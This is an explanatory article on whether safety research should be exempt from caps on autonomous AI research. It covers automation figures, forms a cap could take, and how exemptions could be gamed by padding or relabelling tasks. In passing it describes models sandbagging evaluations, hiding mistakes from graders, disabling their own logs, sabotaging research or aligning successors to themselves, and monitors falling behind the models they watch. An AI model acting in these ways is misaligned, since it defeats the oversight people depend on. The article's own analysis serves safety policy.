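# Exempting alignment and safety research from caps on autonomous AI research

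## What an autonomy cap limits and what a safety exemption would change

An autonomy cap limits how much AI research AI agents may do without close human direction, or which AI models may do it. AI agents are language models that can write and run code, read the results and carry on to the next step, often for hours and often in teams. A safety exemption leaves some or all safety research out of the cap. With an exemption, a company could give AI agents a larger share of its safety research than of its work on making models more capable.

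Caps of this kind are one way of pacing AI, which means deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced AI improves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". If that is the purpose, a cap that slows safety research by the same amount looks self-defeating. Yet people who favour pacing disagree about the exemption. Some would exempt safety research, some would exempt nothing, and some would require companies to publish their research instead of sorting it into kinds.

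### How much AI research AI agents already do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four stages: thinking up and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. AI agents now take part in all four, though not equally well.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers can hand Claude a loosely described problem and leave the method open. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days.

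Agents do best when someone else has set the goal and decided how to score it. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

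People still choose the problems, judge which results to trust and decide when an approach is a dead end, though models may be getting closer to people in these skills too. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had led a session off course, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's 51% of the time. For the best April 2026 model, the figure was 64%. This fixed set of moments is useful for comparing models, but the result doesn't show that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's in general, because Anthropic chose moments at which the human choice left room for improvement.

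The published figure closest to what an autonomy cap would limit comes from Anthropic. It is the share of the company's research and development work that AI systems completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If it had kept rising at the same average pace, Anthropic would have reached a 30% cap within about a month.

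By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure measures authorship and is easy to confuse with the previous one. An engineer may have directed and reviewed the work throughout, so a company could let AI write nearly all its code and still be well below a cap on autonomous work.

Chan and colleagues quote a general statement that nearly every part of OpenAI uses AI assistance and that code-running agents help in "training, evaluating, and securing future models". GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Google similarly says it uses AI in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas, though more in some tasks than in others. Neither statement gives the share of research that runs without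 people, so neither can be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

Neither of Anthropic's two figures separates safety research from capabilities research, even though the debate is about whether to treat the two differently. In the measurement paper, Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams, and they recommend that companies start tracking how fast each kind of research is being automated.

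The worry behind a cap is a feedback loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models and so enlarges the effective research workforce. Whether the loop speeds up depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, written *r*, which compares the growth in research labour with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI systems do all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and accelerates above 1. The intelligence-explosion paper by Chan and colleagues cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

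Those conditions are far from certain. The estimates rest on limited data and simple models, and the same paper lists several things that could slow the loop, including scarce computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more. An autonomy cap would slow it deliberately. It would also keep people involved in the research, which matters because researchers who no longer do the work may lose the chance, and eventually the expertise, to notice when something has gone wrong. Someone who wants a cap mainly to slow capabilities has little reason to apply it to safety research. For someone who wants it mainly to keep people watching the agents, the case for an exemption depends on whether agents need less watching when they do safety research.

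### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is research meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. Examples include rewriting training code so that a model trains in half the time, and building a set of practice problems that teaches a model to handle longer programming jobs.

Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to act as its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluation and monitoring. Examples include testing whether a model hides its mistakes from the people grading it and building a monitor to catch an agent trying to switch off its own logs.

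The term "AI research and development" usually covers both capabilities and safety research. The measurement paper by Chan and colleagues, for example, defines it to include capabilities, safety, and security research. A legislature that used this definition in a cap would also limit safety research unless it added an exemption.

Both definitions depend on what the research is meant to do, but its results can differ from its purpose. Dual-use safety research is safety research whose results can also make models more capable, and spillover is the resulting gain in capabilities. For example, Anthropic ran an experiment in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after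 training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Still, a method that gets good performance from a strong model under weak supervision could plausibly help both to control that model and to make it more useful.

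### Forms of cap

The most direct form of cap limits the share of research tasks that AI agents may complete without close human direction. A regulator would need to define the unit (tasks, hours of work, computing power), decide how much human involvement makes a task no longer autonomous, and decide which work counts toward the total. Each choice is open to dispute. If the unit is tasks, a company can split one job into ten, and whether a researcher who glances at a result before approving it has directed the work depends on the definition. The measurement paper proposes indirect indicators that could help, such as how researchers spend their time, how a company distributes its computing power, what permissions AI systems hold, and how much of the research budget goes to capital. The paper warns that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics work best in combination.

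A waiting period restricts which models may do AI research, but not how much research they do. It sets a minimum time between finishing a model and using it to develop further models. An age limit expresses the same restriction as a minimum model age, which one proposal, part of the case for exempting safety research, sets at nine months. During the wait, a company can still automate any amount of research with its older models, so the rule causes only a modest delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the pace of AI development. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one.

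The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that the ranges around these medians are wide, and because both analyses rely on the same group's modelling, their agreement is not independent confirmation. If going without the newest model for two months deprives capabilities research only of that model's improvement over its predecessor, then a waiting period without an exemption would usually deprive safety research of only the same improvement. The exception is work that needs the new model itself, such as testing how it behaves.

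A third form limits the computing power that a company may spend on capabilities research. Computing power goes into experiments and into running the agents, so a limit on it restrains automated research from both ends without anyone having to decide what counts as autonomous. Its force depends on an open question. On the limited data available, the intelligence-explosion paper finds that a runaway acceleration driven by software could not happen if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Lifland and his colleagues favour caps on the computing power for AI research over Amodei's plan to block individual models at capability thresholds. A limit that names capabilities research leaves safety research out by definition, which turns the exemption into a question of bookkeeping: which chips were doing which work. (The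 mirror image is a safety compute floor, a rule that a minimum share of a company's computing power must go to safety research.)

### What an exemption does to the numbers

The effect of exempting safety research from a cap on the share of autonomous work depends on a drafting detail. Suppose a company runs 900 capabilities tasks and 100 safety tasks a month under a 30% cap.

With no exemption, the cap applies to all 1,000 tasks, and AI agents may do any 300 of them autonomously. The company could use all 300 for capabilities research and leave people to direct every safety task, and under commercial pressure it might well do so.

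Now suppose safety tasks are excluded from both the autonomous count and the total. The cap then applies only to the 900 capabilities tasks, of which 270 may be autonomous, and all 100 safety tasks may be autonomous as well. For a company that had used its full allowance of 300 on capabilities, this exemption tightens the limit on autonomous capabilities research by 30 tasks. A company that had split its allowance in proportion, with 270 capabilities tasks and 30 safety tasks, could keep the same amount of autonomous capabilities research and do another 70 safety tasks autonomously.

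If the exemption instead removes safety tasks only from the numerator, they no longer count as autonomous work but still count toward the total. The company may then automate 300 capabilities tasks (30% of 1,000) plus all its safety tasks. If it adds 1,000 automated safety tasks, useful or not, the total becomes 2,000 and the allowance for capabilities doubles to 600, which is two thirds of all its capabilities work.

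| Treatment of safety tasks | Autonomous capabilities tasks allowed | Autonomous safety tasks allowed | Capabilities allowance after adding 1,000 automated safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Up to 300, shared with safety | Up to 100, from the same 300 | None: the added tasks alone exceed the new limit of 600 |
| Out of both sides | 270 | All 100 | 270 |
| Out of the numerator only | 300 | All 100 | 600 |

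If a company has *C* capabilities tasks, *S* safety tasks and a cap of *k*, excluding safety tasks from both the numerator and the denominator limits agents to *k* × *C* capabilities tasks, regardless of *S*. Excluding them from the numerator only raises the limit to *k* × (*C* + *S*), so each extra safety task raises it by *k*. At a 30% cap, about 2,000 extra safety tasks would let the company in the example automate all 900 of its capabilities tasks, and the cap would have no effect. This is a practical concern because AI agents can easily generate small evaluation tasks in bulk.

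A cap without an exemption has a milder version of the same weakness. Another 1,000 safety tasks would also raise its limit to 600, but the company would have to put people in charge of those tasks to keep the whole allowance free for capabilities. Human direction is expensive, which discourages the company from raising its limit this way.

Removing safety tasks from both the numerator and the denominator stops this padding, but it does not stop relabelling, which means reporting capabilities research as safety research to escape the cap. If the company reports 100 of its 900 capabilities tasks as safety, the cap allows it to run 30% of the remaining 800 autonomously, or 240. It can also run the 100 relabelled tasks autonomously, for a total of 340 instead of the intended 270. Each relabelled task therefore lets the company run 0.7 more tasks autonomously. If safety tasks are removed only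 from the numerator, each relabelled task allows one more, because the total does not shrink.

A waiting period does not depend on a fraction, so a company cannot loosen it by running more safety tasks. Exempting safety research lets the new model do that research from its first day. A company also cannot loosen a fixed limit on computing power for capabilities research by running more safety tasks. If the limit is a percentage of all the company's computing, however, more safety tasks raise the total and therefore the amount allowed for capabilities research.

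### What present rules and proposals provide

No text discussed here legally obliges a company to limit automated AI research. The most specific language is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), which suggests a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded auditors, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Embedded auditors, whom Amodei calls embedded evaluators, are outside inspectors with employee-like access to a company's internal systems. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei treats it as a spectrum, from mundane uses that companies have relied on for years to a model that builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI cannot yet do the latter but may be able to soon.

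His speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, according to the passage Lifland quotes, companies could not use a markedly stronger new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". The wording contains no explicit exemption for safety research and does not need one, because it restricts only work that enhances capabilities.

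Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company promises to keep that model away from "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Safety and security work can still use the model during those two weeks, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026, *AI*). So the only waiting period that a leading company is known to have accepted already exempts safety work.

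The two wordings differ slightly, in a way that matters for dual-use safety research. Anthropic's promise is based on the aim of the research, so a safety project that made the next model more capable as a side effect would stay outside the restriction. Amodei's draft for legislation refers to using a model to *enhance* capabilities, which an agency could read as a test of effects. The same project might then have to wait. Neither text specifies who would decide whether a project is restricted.

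Safety research exempted from the waiting period would still be subject to the rest of the package. Amodei wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and he wants the government to have the power to block internal deployment that poses an unacceptable risk. Neither measure depends on the model's purpose, so a company that wanted its newest model only for safety research would still need the assessment and could still face a block. The pacing element, however, would give companies a commercial reason to automate safety research. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that this element would stop the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Faster safety research would therefore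 bring the next model closer.

Amodei calls Anthropic's own steps voluntary, and by Parekh's account he presents them as experiments that the company has not made permanent. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's 14-day wait is well short of the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone, though he said the company may lengthen it. Häggström is scathing about the gap. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would come before humans lose control, and calculates that the waits would total 84 days. Lifland is less critical, calling the commitment "non-negligible" and useful as practice. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

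Anthropic has also postponed pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It is moving more than 100 staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. Neither step limits what its AI agents do. The company's other research continues during the postponement. In Lifland's modelling, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

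Six AI companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei credits the accord with advocating steps similar to embedded auditors. None of the commitments in these accounts limits automated research, so safety research has no cap to be exempted from, and each signatory remains free to automate both safety research and other AI research as far as it likes. That could change if the accord became legally binding, which the White House was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even then, a duty to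 submit to audits would not be a cap, although having auditors already inside the companies would make a cap easier to enforce.

A law could also govern frontier AI without mentioning research, and its effect on safety research would depend on what it regulated. If it only required official approval before an advanced model's release, a company could still use an unreleased model internally for both safety and capabilities research. If the law let a regulator block dangerous models from internal use too, as Amodei wants, a block would also stop any safety research the model was doing. A law that let a regulator limit how fast capabilities grow would be closer to an autonomy cap, because the regulator might do so by limiting automated research. Unless the law settled the matter, the regulator would then have to decide whether safety research counts. In principle, a limit on capability growth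 would cover safety research only where it also advanced capabilities, while a limit on automated AI research in general would cover all automated safety research.

States might cap autonomous AI research before the federal government does. Amodei would leave them room to do so, since he thinks a federal act should mainly set a floor and states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under this approach, one state could exempt safety research from its cap while another did not.

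Any legislature that tried would soon find that it lacked the necessary figures. The intelligence-explosion paper finds that existing reporting duties either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies should report. The 26% figure is available because Anthropic chose to publish it. A regulator enforcing a 30% cap would need such a figure from every company, calculated by a common method. If the cap had an exemption, the regulator would need two figures from each company, one for exempt research and one for the rest.

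## The case for exempting safety research

Keeping separate figures for exempt and other research is worthwhile only if the exempt research makes AI safer. People who favour an exemption argue that the time gained from a cap lowers risk mainly if safety research advances during it. They think AI agents could do much of that research, so a cap on all automated AI research would hold back safety work as well as dangerous research.

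### What the time is for

Amodei thinks slowing AI down in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show the behaviour that worries him, so researchers can learn from them. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if a slowdown gave them another year or two before models reach critical capabilities and they spent that time on alignment.

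The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July wanted the option of a slowdown so that industry, government and society could address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Anthropic had said in June that a slowdown would let alignment research and social institutions keep up with the technology, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

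The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted, so pacing by the United States alone could gain a year or so at most. The amount of safety research done in that time therefore matters a great deal.

Waiting also adds risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from capabilities to safety gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers of each capability level. For example, if models at some level carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, the total risk would be about 6% over six months and 11% over twelve. Safety research would have to halve the monthly risk to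 offset the extra six months.

Gan's results are a good reason not to restrict safety research, but also a reason to doubt that a cap is the best way to free up resources for it. In the baseline version of the model, extra safety research at customers' expense, concentrated early and without delaying any capability, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better for the same loss to customers, so nearly all the benefit came from the additional safety research. The model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that lowers later risk, so its results are not evidence that real safety research does.

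### How a uniform cap slows the remedy

An example shows what a cap does when it covers capabilities and safety research equally. Suppose a company makes ten units of progress a month in each, and AI agents contribute six of those ten. A dangerous capability is 100 units away. Without a cap, the company reaches it in ten months, with 100 units of safety knowledge.

A cap that halves the agents' contribution to both kinds of research reduces each to seven units a month. The company then takes a little over 14 months to reach the dangerous capability, and it still has 100 units of safety knowledge when it does. If the cap applies only to capabilities research, the company reaches the capability on the same date but has about 143 units.

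The exemption helps less if people do more of the safety research. If agents contribute only three of the ten units of safety progress, the uniform cap leaves safety research at 8.5 units a month, and the company arrives with about 121 units. The exemption then adds about 21 units instead of 43. Its value depends heavily on how far companies have automated their safety research, which they do not report separately. The example also counts an agent's unit of safety knowledge as equal to a person's, which a sceptic would reject. And it leaves out benefits of delay that need no research, such as more time for public deliberation, which Amodei also wants.

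Automating safety research becomes more valuable as models improve. The AI Futures Project argues that a month of delay is worth more late in an acceleration than early, partly because the AI systems available by then will be smarter and able to help with alignment and governance. A uniform cap would restrict the use of these systems in safety research when they could help most.

Chan and colleagues point out that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, AI could speed up defences as much as attacks. Vaccines are harder to speed up, because someone has to manufacture them and give them to people one by one. Much alignment research consists of writing code, running experiments on models and reading the results, so AI agents could accelerate it too.

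Anthropic's postponement of its next model's pre-training is a small example of agents making use of the time a delay provides. Reuters reported that Amodei said in his November essay that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. According to Parekh's account of the essay, Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding them. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were. Fixing security flaws is also more routine than solving alignment, but a broad cap on autonomous research could have slowed this work.

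### Testing a new model with an equally strong one

A narrower argument for an exemption is that some safety work may need the newest model, or one equally strong. This argument holds even if AI agents turn out to be poor alignment researchers.

The case for an exemption is clearest for testing, because nobody can test a model without running it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant partly to give human researchers more time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, according to a passage from Amodei quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). A wait that also barred the company from experimenting on the model would defeat that purpose.

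Some safety tests closely resemble the research that a cap would restrict. The AI Futures Project worries that companies could deliberately make their models underperform when an evaluator measures their ability to do AI research, which would hide how fast the models were improving. It suggests fine-tuning the models (training them a little further) on AI research tasks to see whether a hidden ability emerges. This test requires training a new model to do AI research, so a rule that kept new models away from AI research and made no exception for testing could forbid it.

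The case for exempting monitoring research is less direct. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) observes that if automation made AI development 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it to keep up. Companies will not find that many reviewers, so AI systems will have to do much of the monitoring. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem and note that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. A monitor much weaker than the model it watches may not understand what it sees, and models improve so quickly that a monitor could fall far behind within a year.

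Under a limit on the age of models used for research, though, the research agents would be old too, so a monitor of the same age would match them. The problem would come from newer models used outside research. The AI Futures Project expects that an age limit would probably lead companies to release models to the public before using them in their own AI research. A company would then have to use older models to help build and test safeguards for its newest public model. It could partly compensate for an older monitor's weakness by giving it more computing power or fuller logs, and it might have more reason to trust a model it had watched for months. It is therefore plausible that a monitor needs to be as strong as the model it watches, but nobody has established this as firmly as the need to run a model in order to test it.

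### Proposals that favour safety research

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes that government and industry prepare a plan now and act on it only if certain risks appear. They would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move computing power and staff away from that research. Some of these resources would go into spreading existing AI through customer services and new applications. The rest would go into making further automation safer, by improving the models or by making society more resilient, for example with stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

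IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI, to draft guidelines for such a shift. The guidelines would cover how to divide resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, and how to keep AI companies commercially viable during the shift. IFP does not think today's level of automation justifies carrying out the plan. It is also friendlier to automated research than many people who want a cap, and hopes that the safety work would solve enough problems for automated research to continue.

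IFP's restriction would apply to research that poses severe risks, so safety research would need an exemption only if it posed such risks itself. This avoids classifying all AI research by purpose, but someone would have to decide which activities are dangerous. An automated alignment project that used a very capable model with little supervision might be restricted despite its aim.

Chan and colleagues separate the question of how to pace automated AI research from the question of how to steer AI development, while a safety exemption combines the two. They recommend that governments develop ways to pace the research, such as requiring adequate monitoring before a company scales it up or limiting how much capabilities may grow in a given period. They also recommend that governments decide whether and how to steer development, with alignment and safety research as one possible priority alongside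 beneficial uses such as finding treatments for neglected diseases. Where existing incentives fall short, they suggest tax incentives, allocations of computing power, prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if someone develops it). They do not propose an exemption, and a government could follow their advice by subsidising safety research while holding it to the same monitoring requirements as other automated AI research.

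Steering is an older idea, known as differential development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies it to proposals for an international AI project. The project would have a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at AI that could meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or could produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could keep building other advanced AI, and governments would reward the most helpful kinds with grants, prizes and purchase commitments.

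Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, describes the note as work in progress. Its examples of helpful AI include systems for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiating agreements and rapid education. Alignment research is not on the list, and the proposed restriction would make it hard to add, because the restriction depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it is used. A model that could carry out alignment experiments on its own would need to be good at machine-learning engineering, so it would probably count as able to automate AI research. Forethought's proposal therefore supports the principle of putting protective technology first, but outside the international project it could prevent companies from building the agents that a safety exemption is meant to allow.

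The proposal closest to an autonomy cap with a safety exemption is one of several options from the AI Futures Project. It would let companies conduct AI research only with models that finished training some minimum time earlier, "perhaps 9 months". A more complicated version would set a maximum capability score instead of a minimum age. The limit would slow the acceleration, especially at high levels of capability. It would also delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves instead of to people.

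Ideally, the AI Futures Project would make exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop them if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. Its hesitation is about enforcement, since it argues that even during a complete pause on improving frontier models, it would be desirable to continue safety research if a regulator could manage it. The exception for safety research also conflicts somewhat with one purpose of the limit, because a new model given alignment work would be well placed to align its successor to itself, which is what the group fears most. Exceptions for testing and monitoring carry less of this risk as long as people decide what to do with the results.

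### Full, partial and named-activity exemptions

A full exemption frees all safety research from the cap. Its main attraction is that it covers every line of research, since nobody knows which one will solve the hardest alignment problems. A company can automate work on a new idea immediately, without asking a regulator to amend a list. Anthropic's voluntary wait already works this way. A full exemption also produces the largest gain in the example above, raising safety knowledge from 100 units to 143. But the regulator has to accept that AI agents may do all of a company's safety research without close human direction. It also has to enforce the boundary between safety research and other research, with a great deal of valuable work on both sides.

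A partial exemption would give safety research a higher cap than capabilities research. None of the proposals above includes one, but it would suit people who want faster safety research with humans still involved. If agents could do up to 30% of capabilities tasks and 60% of safety tasks autonomously, people would still direct at least 40% of the safety research and so keep some of the expertise they need to judge the rest. The regulator could raise the 60% cap as evidence about the agents' reliability came in, which is easier than withdrawing a full exemption after companies have reorganised around it.

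A higher cap for safety research also reduces what a company gains from relabelling, compared with a full exemption. With separate caps of 30% for capabilities and 60% for safety, the company in the earlier example, which has 900 capabilities tasks and 100 safety tasks, may run 270 and 60 of them autonomously, or 330 in all. If it reports 100 capabilities tasks as safety, the limits become 240 and 120, or 360 in all. It therefore gains 0.3 of an autonomous task for each task it relabels, compared with 0.7 under a full exemption. The company could still run all 100 relabelled tasks autonomously, but only by giving most of its real safety tasks back to people. However, any particular cap is hard to defend, and a cap of 60% may start to restrict safety research just when agents become good enough to be most useful.

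Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a different compromise for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. She would put a hard limit on how much AI systems may speed up the project's research, so that people can keep up with reviewing it. Within that limit, the project would prepare detailed safety agendas and experiments for automated researchers before they arrive. This gives safety research priority without exempting it from the limit. The plan would work best in an organisation whose leaders can decide what the agents do, which is easier to arrange in a single government project than among competing companies.

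The third possibility is to exempt only named activities, such as running a fixed set of safety tests or monitoring the logs of agents at work. An auditor can check these activities against records of which model ran, what task it performed and what happened to the output. The rule can also attach conditions to each activity. For example, it could let evaluators fine-tune a new model on AI research tasks but require them to delete the improved copy afterwards.

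The AI Futures Project's suggested exceptions mix two kinds of exemption. A rule could describe testing and monitoring fairly closely, but safety research is the whole category, and including it turns a short list into nearly a full exemption. Dropping safety research from the list would remove most of the difficulty and still satisfy the argument about testing. It would do little for the argument that a cap gives alignment research more time, because the search for new alignment methods would remain under the cap. A legislator who accepts only the testing argument should therefore be content with exempting named activities, while one who hopes AI agents will solve alignment problems during the delay needs a full exemption or a generous partial one.

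### Whether companies would use the permission

An exemption allows a company to automate its safety research but does not require it to. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that AI companies had no detailed public plans for their future automated researchers and would have extremely strong incentives to use them to improve their own models. A cap on capabilities research weakens that incentive by limiting how many agents a company can use for that purpose. But the company can sell the computing power it saves instead of using it for safety research. The AI Futures Project names serving customers and safety research as the two main uses for computing power that pacing frees up, and only the first brings in revenue directly.

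There is some evidence that a company will choose safety over capabilities. According to Parekh, the staff Anthropic is moving to alignment, security and safeguards include several of its most senior capabilities researchers. That is a real sacrifice in a close race, but it is one company's voluntary decision.

Given this objection, an exemption needs to be paired with another measure. Options include the tax incentives and prizes proposed by Chan and colleagues, and government subsidies for the computing power used by companies' alignment teams, as IFP suggests. A safety compute floor would require companies to devote a minimum amount of computing power to safety research. Amodei's capability thresholds would give them a commercial motive to do this research.

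None of this makes a uniform cap more attractive. The cap would hold back companies that would automate their safety research if allowed, while an honest exemption would change nothing at companies that wouldn't. The cap would also make the subsidies less effective, because a company with new money for safety research would have to hire people to direct much of the extra work, and experienced safety researchers are harder to get than computing power.

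## The case against any exemption

Some people would apply the cap to safety research too, knowing that this would slow safety research down. They argue that an exemption would make the cap harder to enforce and give companies a reason to build the agents that the cap is meant to delay. They also fear that an exemption would leave agents doing dangerous work with too little supervision, and keep agents and chips ready for capabilities research if the rules collapsed. These arguments come from different people, several of whom would accept an exemption that a regulator could enforce.

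### Fewer judgements for the regulator

The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is a temporary pause in which companies may use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers, leaving any spare chips idle. Nobody could train a frontier model, and safety teams would have no more computing power for experiments than capabilities teams. The group thinks the US government could impose a rule like this with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap.

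An auditor enforcing the pause has to find out whether the chips were serving customers. If safety research were exempt, the auditor would also have to judge what each internal experiment was for and whether its results could make models more capable. This difficulty is why the AI Futures Project is hesitant about letting safety research continue during a pause.

Hardware limits can help enforce some restrictions on AI, but not a cap that exempts safety research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) notes that training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections so that the chips can run models but not train them. However, an agent testing a safety monitor and an agent rewriting training code are both finished models,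 so both could still run on those chips. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look at what the agents were doing.

The customers-only rule still requires some judgement. A company could ask an outside firm to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would rely on auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties to enforce this. It admits that companies could still stockpile training data for later and that their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

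The pause would still allow some automated safety research. A university could buy access to a model and set agents to work on a safety problem, just as another customer could with a capabilities problem. But outsiders usually cannot inspect the internals of a company's private models, so interpretability research on the newest models would suffer most.

Refusing an exemption simplifies enforcement less under an autonomy cap than under a complete pause. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do with practice. But they would not have to decide whether the research was for safety or capabilities, and companies would have no reason to relabel capabilities work as safety research. These advantages matter most in an emergency, when a government has no trained auditors and losing a few weeks of safety experiments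 does little harm. The longer the cap lasts, the more safety research it holds back and the more time the government has to train auditors who could handle an exemption.

### The same agents can do both kinds of research

An agent that can do an alignment project unaided needs the same research skills as one that works on capabilities. A company that builds such an agent for its safety team has therefore also built an automated capabilities researcher, and only the cap stops the company from using it as one.

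Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks. Their agreement aims to halt progress before anyone creates AI that can automate AI research. They argue that once such AI exists, controlling how companies train models would not be enough. Governments would also have to control what finished models do, which would require more invasive inspection.

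There is also reason to think agents will master capabilities research before alignment research. Lermen (2026) points out in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that capabilities research has clear scores to aim for. On one test of fixing real software problems, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment has some benchmarks, including one for interpretability tools, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is honest or would accept correction. Alignment researchers also face conceptual questions, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

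A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that a company can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue, while people have to judge alignment themselves and may get it wrong. If Lermen and this reader are right, an agent good enough to solve hard alignment problems will already be more than good enough to speed up capabilities research.

Supporters of an exemption could reply that companies can do safety research with the models they already have. Anthropic's agents were already completing 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, so the company could let them do more of its safety work without building anything new. An exemption could cover only models on a fixed list, or models above a minimum age, such as the nine months the AI Futures Project suggests. The company would then have no reason to train a stronger research agent for its safety team.

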